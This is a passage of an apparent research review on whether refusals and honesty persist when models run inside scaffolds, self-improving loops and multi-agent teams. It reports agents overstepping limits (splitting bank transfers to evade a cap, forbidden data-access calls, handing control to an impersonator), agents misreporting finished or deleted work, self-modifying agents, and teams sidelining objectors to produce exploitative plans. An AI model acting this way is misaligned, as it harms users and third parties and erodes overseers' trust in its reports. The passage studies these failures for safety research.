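| Three drafts and a picker | Harmful completions | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

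The warnings recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals in both the memory and workflow experiments. They seem to reduce task performance only slightly. With the warning about memories, SE-Agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

The warning had little effect on the picker. If each of the three drafts had an independent 54.4% chance of being harmful, a picker that always preferred a harmless draft could have reduced harmful completions to 0.544³, or 16%. The actual figure was 77.5%. Either the picker largely ignored the warning, or most requests produced three harmful drafts, leaving no harmless one to choose. The second possibility would again suggest that selection was not the main problem.

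Shao and colleagues point out that the repair came only after people had found the workflow's weak step. A developer can't easily write warnings for a workflow that the search has not yet produced. AFlow's score could have included a safety test, but in this experiment it measured only programming.

### Programs that search for a high score

In the experiments described so far, the model's prompt included the harmful request or the earlier ratings. Some loops give the model much less chance to detect a problem. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs and prompts a language model to write variations on the better ones. An evaluator, usually code supplied by the user, runs and scores each variation. The highest-scoring programs become the basis for the next round.

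*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. For many problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for a solution instead of writing the solution directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best candidate it finds. A single call to the language model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of candidates the model never sees.

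Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator strongly affects performance. One of their examples can show how a small flaw in the evaluator could mislead the search. The problem is to draw as many links as possible between 50 points without forming any triangles or four-sided loops. A natural score counts the links and subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape. The best valid answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links. Adding another link creates one triangle and six four-sided loops. If the penalty is only 0.1 per shape, the extra link gains 1 point and loses 0.7 in penalties, so an invalid answer with 176 links scores 175.3 and beats the correct one.

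A program that added and removed links at random, without any language model, would also select the invalid answer, so a result like this would be no evidence that the model wanted to cheat. The model might have written an honest search program that then found the flaw in the score by itself. Showing that the model intended the exploit would require further evidence, such as a comment in its code about the weak penalty, or a program designed to produce forbidden shapes from the start.

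Changing the model while keeping the evaluator is another way to separate their effects. Georgiev and colleagues did this to study cost. On one fairly simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but repeated cheap runs could still beat the best published bound for a few dollars. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap ones added variety. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate solutions. The choice of model thus affected how fast and how far the search progressed, as measured by the evaluator.

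This arrangement makes a trained disposition less useful than in the firm's loop, where the assistant writes every winning plan. Here the winning object comes from ordinary code running outside the model. The model can refuse to write a search program, but once it writes one, it can't control what the program finds. The remedy has to be in the evaluator, such as a rule that gives a score of zero to any graph with a forbidden shape. Such a rule is easy to write for graphs but much harder to write for business plans.

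### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves solutions to a problem that the user sets, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent itself. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

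Their system starts with one programming agent, built on a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, it does the following:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examines records of its own test performance and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which creates a new agent.
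4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long prompts, and steps for reviewing their own work.

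Zhang and colleagues assume that a higher score on these tests means a better programmer, and that a better programmer will also be better at improving itself. The first assumption would fail if an agent made a change that helped only on the tests. Part of their evidence that this did not happen is that the new features also helped with other models, tests and tasks. Checking whether improvements transfer in this way is useful for any outer loop, because a trick that exploits one evaluator should stop working with another. But this check would not reveal a fault that both evaluators miss, and a programming test will generally not show whether an agent has become less likely to refuse malicious requests.

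The rule for entering the archive also selects directly for agents that modify themselves. If an agent makes a change that leaves it unable to edit code, the system discards it. The system would probably also discard a version that declined to edit itself, for whatever reason. After many rounds, the archive contains only agents that modify themselves, whether or not the underlying model has any tendency to seek this out. An observer who saw only the final agents could easily attribute their self-modification to a motive rather than to the rule.

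Selection is otherwise fairly gentle, because every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, even if it scores low. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because a change with no immediate benefit may lead to a good one later. This matters for safety because careful but slower agents can stay in the archive, and so can agents with undetected faults.

### When the loop can change its own rules

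The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the process that chooses parents and maintains the archive, which gives people a fixed place to put a safety test. More of the process is editable in Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes as systems whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. If an agent can edit a procedure that its score depends on, it can raise the score either by improving or by making the procedure more lenient, and the score alone won't show which it did.

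Other designs change what the loop rewards, or when it acts. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are together. This could favour a change that does nothing useful at first but makes later versions better at improving themselves. It would then be harder to predict the change's effects by testing the first agent that has it. Live-SWE-Agent modifies its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a problem.

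Shao and colleagues recommend that developers record every self-modification, keep earlier versions so they can restore one, and run safety tests before a change takes effect. They also want a person to review any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety constraints. The Darwin Gödel Machine already pauses to test each new agent on programming problems, so a developer could add a set of harmful requests to that test. An agent that rewrites its tools in the middle of a job would need safety tests each time it makes a change.

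## Do trained refusals and honesty survive inside an agent scaffold?

A scaffold can change how a model behaves even when no outer loop chooses among the model's answers or rewrites its prompts. The scaffold controls what the model reads, may split a request into parts, and turns some of the model's output into actions. Researchers can test whether refusals and honesty carry over by giving a model the same requests with and without a scaffold. The results so far depend greatly on whether the model has to answer a question or carry out a task.

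### The same questions in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, mostly studied answers. The main experiment scored 60,112 responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. There were four tests:

- BBQ asks questions about short passages to see whether the model falls back on social stereotypes.
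- TruthfulQA checks whether it repeats common misconceptions.
- A combination of two tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, checks whether it refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.
- A sycophancy test checks whether it sides with the user on matters of opinion.

The models answered questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also uses. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the original could revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model broke a question into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the results.

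| Share of safe answers | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tests | 75.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

Gringras decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if its effect was reliably within two points. ReAct and the critic met this standard on the combined score, while map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points.

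The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that can do damage, for example by sending an email or moving money. The models had only a calculator, a text search within the prompt and a scratchpad, and used them in about a quarter of the runs.

An average score can also rise even if a model refuses fewer dangerous requests. Map-reduce raised the score on the refusal test by 8.4 points, but three quarters of the requests in that test are harmless. If a scaffold reduced refusals of harmless and dangerous requests by 10 points each, the score would rise by 5. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of dangerous requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

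The critic's small overall effect also combines opposite changes. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ passages that don't contain the answer, where the right response is to say so, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that do.

Gringras traced such effects to the wording of the review instructions. In a further experiment, every chain made the same four calls, and only the instructions differed. Mild wording changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2). With these instructions, the models more often replied that the answer was unknown when the passage contained it. BBQ counts these replies as failures, though they look more like excessive caution than prejudice.

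### Losing the answer options

Map-reduce changed the questions. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, but the sub-questions almost never included the answer options. Only the final call received the full question, and it had to choose an option based on answers to different questions.

Gringras reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA with the answer options added to every sub-question. Across five models, ordinary map-reduce had lost 173 safe answers compared with direct use. Restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share recovered ranged from 91% for Opus to none for Llama 4.

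A large part of the decline therefore seems to come from how the scaffold passed on the question, and that part is not evidence that the models had become less honest or more prejudiced. DeepSeek V3.2 chose a biased answer to 2.7% of the ambiguous BBQ questions when asked directly and to 28.9% under map-reduce. A firm that used this scaffold to screen job applicants would still be exposed to that bias, whatever its cause.

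In another experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. The open-ended version raised the sycophancy score from 33.7% to 53.3% and the BBQ score from 94.3% to 99.2%. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 85.4% to 76.2%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of each difference may come from the scoring.

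Changing the question format can even reverse how two models rank. GPT-5.2 was less sycophantic than Opus on multiple-choice questions (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus was less sycophantic on open-ended ones (75.0% to 60.0%). If a developer reports results from only one format, they may be a poor guide to the model's general disposition.

Format alone can't explain why map-reduce lowered scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, though, because open-ended questions raised them. The scores probably fell because the model answered sub-questions without seeing the answer options and then had to choose one of those options.

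### Opposite changes in sycophancy

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score because large changes in individual models cancelled out. The rate at which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% when asked directly to 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%.

One possible cause is that the sub-questions the models write for themselves sometimes mention the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus did this on 50.4% of the questions, and on those it resisted the user's opinion only 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% on the rest. Llama did it on 25.8% of the questions, and resisted 12.4% of the time on those and 35.8% on the rest.

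Gringras presents this as an exploratory analysis. The models may bring up politics mainly on questions where they would have agreed with the user anyway. The difference in how often they did so also can't explain the whole result. If Llama had mentioned the user's views as often as Opus did, and its two rates had stayed the same, it would have resisted about 24% of the time, still more than twice its direct rate.

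How much a model flatters the user therefore depends on what its prompt emphasises, and under map-reduce the model writes part of that prompt itself. A developer can't assume that a scaffold that reduced sycophancy in one model will reduce it in another.

### A test built with one of the tested models

Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software and discloses this as a conflict of interest, since Opus was also one of the six models tested. Opus had the highest direct score among the five models with results on all four tests. Small choices in the software, such as how it extracts an answer from a long reply, could have unintentionally favoured Opus's style.

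The safeguards included automatic scoring, a judge that did not know which model it was scoring, and the same code for every model. When Gringras left Opus out of the analysis, map-reduce lowered the combined score by 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant. This check removes Opus's scores but not any influence Opus had on the software. Gringras therefore wants an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

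Some of the figures changed between versions. Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, put the format difference on BBQ at 16.2 points, while the version of 1 October 2026 puts it at 4.8. The later version also excludes 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the wrong Gemini model. Both versions report a 7.3-point loss under map-reduce.

### When the model can act

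AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, gave an early sign that refusals in chat might not carry over to actions. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), the benchmark's main finding was that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests in an agent scaffold, even without a jailbreak prompt.

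Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared what two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, said and did in a simulated bank. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same prompts with and without a transfer tool. The table shows how often each model recommended a violation in text or attempted one with the tool.

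| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Described as an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, a model without the tool replied that it could not transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it made two transfers of $1,000 each.

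The abstract reports that both models complied perfectly without tools, but the results show this only for Llama. For Mistral, the tool made no difference to plain or emergency requests. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a model without a tool can't make the transfer whether or not it refuses. Still, the increases are large and occurred under identical rules.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the tool increases the pressure to finish the task, and that safety training governs a model's language more than its actions. Pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Llama broke the rules far less often in emergencies than in response to plain requests. The researchers also didn't look inside the models for separate processes behind words and actions. Tool calls are also text the model writes, so training on examples that include them can shape them.

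Yu and colleagues also argue that blocking forbidden actions can hide how often a model attempts them. This is a good reason to count attempts, but one of their figures may exaggerate the effect. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a violation in 82 of 100 runs and completed one in 41. Those runs seem to combine 50 in which the software blocked violations and 50 in which it allowed them. If Llama attempted 41 violations in each group, the gap between attempts and completions would exist only because blocking was on in half the runs.

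### Refusing in words after a forbidden call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models with simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Users asked for data the agent was not supposed to access, sometimes with manipulative wording. The basic instructions told the model to use its tools to help. In one condition, the researchers added a reminder to check authorisation and privacy before every call, and in another they encouraged the model to call tools freely. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call.

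| Model | Basic instructions | With safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A few sentences in the scaffold's prompt can change how often a refusal holds by as much as 57 percentage points. The reminder helped every model. Claude's rate varied least, which Cartagena and Teixeira take as a sign that more of its caution comes from training.

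They also caution that Claude's lead comes mostly from using no tools, which it did in 74% of the runs with basic instructions. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But this comparison leaves out the most successful refusals, since an agent that refuses a forbidden request has good reason not to call any tools. Separating refusal from a general reluctance to use tools would require checking how readily Claude uses them for permitted requests.

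Sometimes a model made a forbidden call and also refused in its final message. Even with the safety reminder, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of tool use in several languages, has separate labels for this combination and for the opposite case, in which a model uses a tool to report the problem or refuse.

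The combination does not always mean that a model says one thing and intends another. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text of the last message, after the tool calls had ended, so an agent that opened a file, saw private records and then declined to share them would count. Its refusal keeps the data from the user but comes too late to prevent the forbidden access. If the agent doesn't mention that access, the refusal is also misleading about what the agent did.

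In one run, Claude identified the request as manipulative and decided not to bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls blocked the calls. But if the scaffold's builder relies on the model to refuse while the model relies on the scaffold to block, nothing may stop the action.

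Blocking reduced how often private data appeared in the models' replies by 6 to 31 points with the basic instructions. It did not make the models noticeably more careful, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. Here the scaffold made the composite system safer without noticeably changing what the component model tried to do.

### From the training scaffold to other scaffolds

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questionnaires might be a poor guide to its actions. These questionnaires describe a situation in a short text and ask the model what it would do. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would.

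An agent in that position might have to infer that it was being replaced from a cheerful email about an upgrade, found among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Nobody would present copying itself as one of two options. The agent would act over many steps, respond to the results, and use whatever memory and planning prompts the scaffold supplied. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that people need strong evidence before assuming that the answers predict the agent's behaviour.

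By this standard, most of Gringras's tests are still questionnaires, even with a scaffold around the model. They can show that a scaffold barely changes a model's answers, but not that those answers match what the model would do with a company's files.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see the same problem in training. They argue that most alignment training still rewards the better of two text replies to a short prompt, while training with tools usually aims to improve capability. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave standard chat-style safety training to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

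The model in that experiment was misaligned before its safety training, so the scaffold did not erode a good disposition. The training produced good behaviour in chat that did not carry over to the scaffold. A developer who looked only at the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved.

The natural remedy is to train the model inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this but argue that good behaviour in the training scaffold may not carry over to others. Customers build their own scaffolds, often with different tools and prompts, and some won't be designed until after training ends. Training in many scaffolds would help, but it takes more computation than chat training, and long tasks are harder to judge.

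A small comparison by Gringras suggests that scaffolds of the same type can have very different effects on a model. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's version of map-reduce but only 4 in a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit. In the LangChain version, every sub-call also received the original question. A developer who trained or tested a model only in that version would have had little warning of the larger drop.

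The argument gives a reason to doubt that dispositions will carry over, but it doesn't show that they usually fail to. Some of the evidence is about ability. For example, a tree search raised a model's success on a number puzzle, but a model can get better at puzzles without becoming less honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also argue that few people would develop scaffolds if a model's answers already predicted what the scaffolded system would do. But firms build scaffolds to get work done, and a scaffold could do that while leaving refusals intact.

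The evidence is preliminary, and nobody knows how much a model's behavior generally differs between chat and agent scaffolds. A developer could measure part of this difference by training a model in several scaffolds and testing it in one not used in training.

### Six agents over 14 days

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks in an isolated environment with real communication tools, whereas controlled tests use short tasks with known rules. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold with memory and scheduled tasks, and could use email, a chat server and a command line. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers made ordinary requests or tried to get the agents to misbehave.

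The study's website (Shapira 2026, published under the same title) describes 16 cases, counting ten as failures and six as safe behaviour. Both kinds occurred in the same agents. An agent called Jarvis refused to share private data from its owner's emails, but forwarded the emails containing the data when a researcher asked for them instead. It later refused repeated requests to alter the data.

Another agent, Ash, rejected 14 different attempts to give it hidden instructions and repeatedly refused to forge an email's sender. But it gave in to one researcher's emotional pressure after more than 12 refusals. An agent that refuses each request 95% of the time has about an even chance of refusing 13 independent requests in a row. In a continuing conversation, each request can also build on the last.

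The counts depend on how one classifies the cases. One of the six "safe" behaviours was an agent teaching another how to download research papers, which is useful but has little to do with safety. One of the ten failures was an agent returning unexplained errors on politically sensitive topics. The website attributes this to restrictions by the model's provider, so this failure may have occurred because the provider's constraints carried over into the scaffold.

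Shapira and colleagues also found that agents sometimes reported finishing a task when they had not, and some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. These agents may have been mistaken rather than lying, because they may not have checked the results. Honesty in chat mostly means reporting what the model knows. An agent also has to find out whether its actions worked, and a model trained to be honest in conversation may not have learned to check.

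The study can't show how often dispositions carry over, because the researchers did not test the models on the same requests in ordinary chat. They also selected representative cases, so the ten failures and six safe behaviours can't be used to estimate a success rate. People initiated most of the actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduled tasks to work independently, partly because the scheduling software was faulty.

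Several failures involved uncertainty about who was giving the orders. In a new chat channel, Ash accepted a researcher posing as its owner and handed over control of its files and settings. The two Claude agents rejected a different impersonator, though their identity check was circular. Training a model to obey its owner more reliably would not have helped Ash, because it was already treating the impersonator as its owner. A scaffold that attached a verified account identity to each message might have let the same model refuse.

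## Does a team of aligned model instances stay aligned?

An agent in a team takes most of its instructions from other agents and often sees only part of the job. Whether copies of a well-behaved model stop one another from doing harm depends partly on how the team handles objections. Suppose each of 11 agents independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a harmful project. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.8^11, or about 91%, so a team that stops at the first objection is much safer than a single agent. But a team that carries on without its objectors stops only if all 11 object, and the chance of that is about one in 49 million.

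### Twelve tasks for one agent or many

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model, mainly Claude Opus 4.1. They call a team an AI organization if its agents have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal.

Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wants to earn more from lending. According to its data, its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who refinance repeatedly and pay late fees. The agents in the organization emailed one another over several rounds, and a "communications director" wrote the proposal. The single agent was given the same list of roles and simulated the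 discussion by itself, so role-playing alone should not explain a difference between the organization and the single agent.

In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a software project among coders, who approved one another's code. One program had to choose 50 news articles that would get many views, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

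Shen and colleagues scored the programs by running them on new data. Language models from several developers rated the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow, so the ethics score measures how well a proposal fits Anthropic's own specification. The rubric covers issues such as discrimination, privacy and personal security.

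With Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business but lower on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points, partly because single agents refused more often and refusals scored very high on ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. In a task about growing a social network, for example, the remaining proposals from single agents averaged 6.53 on ethics, while those from organizations averaged 3.41.

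People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to judge what would happen if the client followed the proposal, and to ignore its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organizations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72, while the language models gave them 0.42 and 0.85. The human ratings therefore support the direction of the result but suggest a somewhat smaller gap. Only one person rated each proposal, so the agreement between raters is unknown, and the raters were not experts in ethics.

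The business rubric penalizes proposals that switch to a more ethical problem than the one the client raised, so the grading creates some of the conflict between the two scores. The ethics rubric has no penalty for refusing a reasonable request. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the results don't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary office work. Still, the organizations also did worse on ethics in the software tasks, which needed no rubric.

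### What the subtasks left out

The bank task shows how a team can overlook a constraint. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed clearer loan terms and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. The organization proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

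The transcripts suggest that the division of labour contributed to this. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned to web searches or financial projections completed their tasks without considering who would pay the fees. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always discussed the ethics.

In the news task, a single agent wrote a formula that reduced an article's score by up to 70% if it was likely to be false. False articles made up 20% of its program's recommendations, and the program got 2.7 million views. In the organization, one agent also promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but it set a target of below 20%, while the original task had asked for below 5%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88% of the finished program's recommendations,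 and the program got 4.1 million views.

The ranking code looks like a mistake. It would make sense in a program that sends suspicious articles to fact-checkers, so the coder may have misunderstood what the list was for. If so, the composite system could act as if its goal were to promote misinformation without any agent in the team favouring it. A more honest component model might not have prevented this, because the coder could have written the same line in good faith.

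Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost information in a similar way when it left the answer options out of its sub-questions. In a team, however, the manager that writes the subtasks is a copy of the model, and it could have told every coder to keep false articles out. A model's training therefore influences how well a team preserves its constraints, but this influence depends on the model's skill at deciding what to tell an instance with less information, which chat training is unlikely to develop.

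### Objections that changed nothing

Some agents in the consulting organizations did object or refuse to take part. Their colleagues ignored their emails and left them off later ones, so the communications director mostly received contributions from agents that had cooperated.

Like a scaffold that retries after a refusal, the team keeps the outputs that move the project forward and drops the rest, even though nobody designed it to select for compliance. The agents that continue can cause this just by trying to finish their own work and choosing whom to email, without wanting to silence anyone.

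Other objections affected only the wording. In the bank proposal, the agents' concerns led to a plan to keep records for defending the scheme to regulators. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to helpfulness. When one agent suggested an unethical strategy, others added caveats instead of rejecting it, much as an assistant tries to accommodate a user's request. If they are right, the model's trained helpfulness weakens its trained disposition to reject unethical strategies.

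Code review also failed to catch problems, and reviewers often just ran the existing tests. In one run of the news task, a coder invented a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict.

A copy of the same model may also give a poor second opinion, since it is likely to make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. The chance of an objection, given as 91% at the start of this section for 11 independent agents, would fall to 20% if they always reacted alike.

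An agent with information the others lack may still fail to persuade them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17% to 36%.

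*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers a simple mathematical explanation for failures of this kind. A group can overturn a wrong initial majority only if its members withhold disagreement at a rate below

c* = γ/(γ + a),

where γ is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer, and a is the rate at which they adopt an answer because another agent has stated it. If they adopt stated answers three times as fast as they correct themselves, c* is one quarter. Telling agents not to withhold dissent improved the results of discussion. So did turning off their reasoning, because reasoning made them more likely to adopt a stated answer and less likely to reconsider.

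The model concerns factual accuracy, so applying it to ethics is speculative. It also doesn't fully describe the consulting teams, where some agents voiced objections and the others carried on anyway. Encouraging dissent would do little for a team whose members can stop emailing the dissenter.

### Nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested a more specific explanation, diffusion of responsibility, on the same two software tasks. Psychologists use this term when people in a group fail to act because each leaves it to someone else. A team of coders could fail this way by never testing the complete program, or by noticing that patients are being harmed and treating this as outside anyone's assignment.

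In the sepsis task, the team had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of those at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 already costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The score therefore shows which goal the agents sacrificed.

A project manager agent assigned parts of the program to eight coder agents, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Across models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

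This is good evidence that teams missed cases partly because nobody checked the whole, but such an adjustment can't prove it. Agents that care more about patients may be more likely both to test the program and to write a cautious one. The reader of the transcripts also knew how each run had turned out, though it was told to record only behaviour it could support with a quotation. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

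When the manager made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety and let it edit any file, the share of sepsis cases the team caught rose by about 26 percentage points. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The coders were the same model in every arrangement, so the model evidently had dispositions that the original division of work did not bring out.

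Srinivasan and colleagues point out that it can be sensible for an agent to stay within its assignment. An agent that rewrites other agents' files whenever it disagrees with them could cause other kinds of harm. But developers train models to follow instructions closely, and in a team that habit can mean that no agent takes responsibility for the safety of the whole system.

### A better component or a better whole?

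If the problem comes from how the agents work together, a better-trained model might not help. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety in agentic work.

A newer model could reduce harm in two ways. It might make single agents and organizations more cautious by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Or it might help organizations in particular, for instance because its agents take a colleague's objection seriously. To separate these, Shen and colleagues used a regression with three coefficients:

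score = baseline + β₁ × (organization) + β₂ × (Opus 4.5) + β₃ × (organization and Opus 4.5).

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The baseline is the score of a single Opus 4.1 agent. With the old model, the gap between an organization and a single agent is β₁. The upgrade changes a single agent's score by β₂ and an organization's by β₂ + β₃, so the interaction term, β₃, is the extra improvement that only organizations get. With the new model, the gap is β₁ + β₃.

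The ethics scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave these values:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change for a single agent (β₂) | Extra change for an organization (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consulting and sepsis tasks, the gap almost disappeared. In the news task, both systems improved by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues conclude that better training of the component model can close the gap, but not reliably.

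They think that, where the gap closed, the upgrade acted specifically on the organizations. However, single agents had little room to improve in those tasks. In the sepsis task, single agents using Opus 4.5 scored close to the maximum of 1. In consulting, single Opus 4.1 agents already averaged 5.75 out of 7 when they wrote a full proposal and 6.86 when they refused. A model that was more cautious everywhere could therefore raise the organizations' scores a lot and the single agents' scores hardly at all, which would also produce a large β₃. In the news task, where single agents had room to improve, β₃ was zero. So the results might reflect general caution more than better teamwork.

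Either way, changing the component model greatly changed what the consulting and sepsis teams did, which is strong evidence that a model's training can influence how the whole team behaves. The change also removed most of the teams' advantage. In consulting, their lead in business scores fell from 0.550 to 0.062.

Even so, averages can hide rare failures. Organizations of Opus 4.5 instances produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in two tasks, one about an auto plant and one about election sentiment. A firm that ran such a team many times and kept the most profitable proposal could end up choosing one of these.

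The improvement did not continue in later models. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team's detection rate for sepsis was 35 percentage points lower than a single agent's with Claude Opus 4.6, and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the difference was 59 points, or about 16 of the 28 cases. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer who tested only the news team could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

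Team design matters too. Opus 4.1 had a sepsis gap of about 15 points in the first study and 5 in the second, which used the same patient data but organised the coders differently. By contrast, Shen and colleagues varied the size, roles and connections of 90 consulting organisations and found that these features made little difference. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered most.

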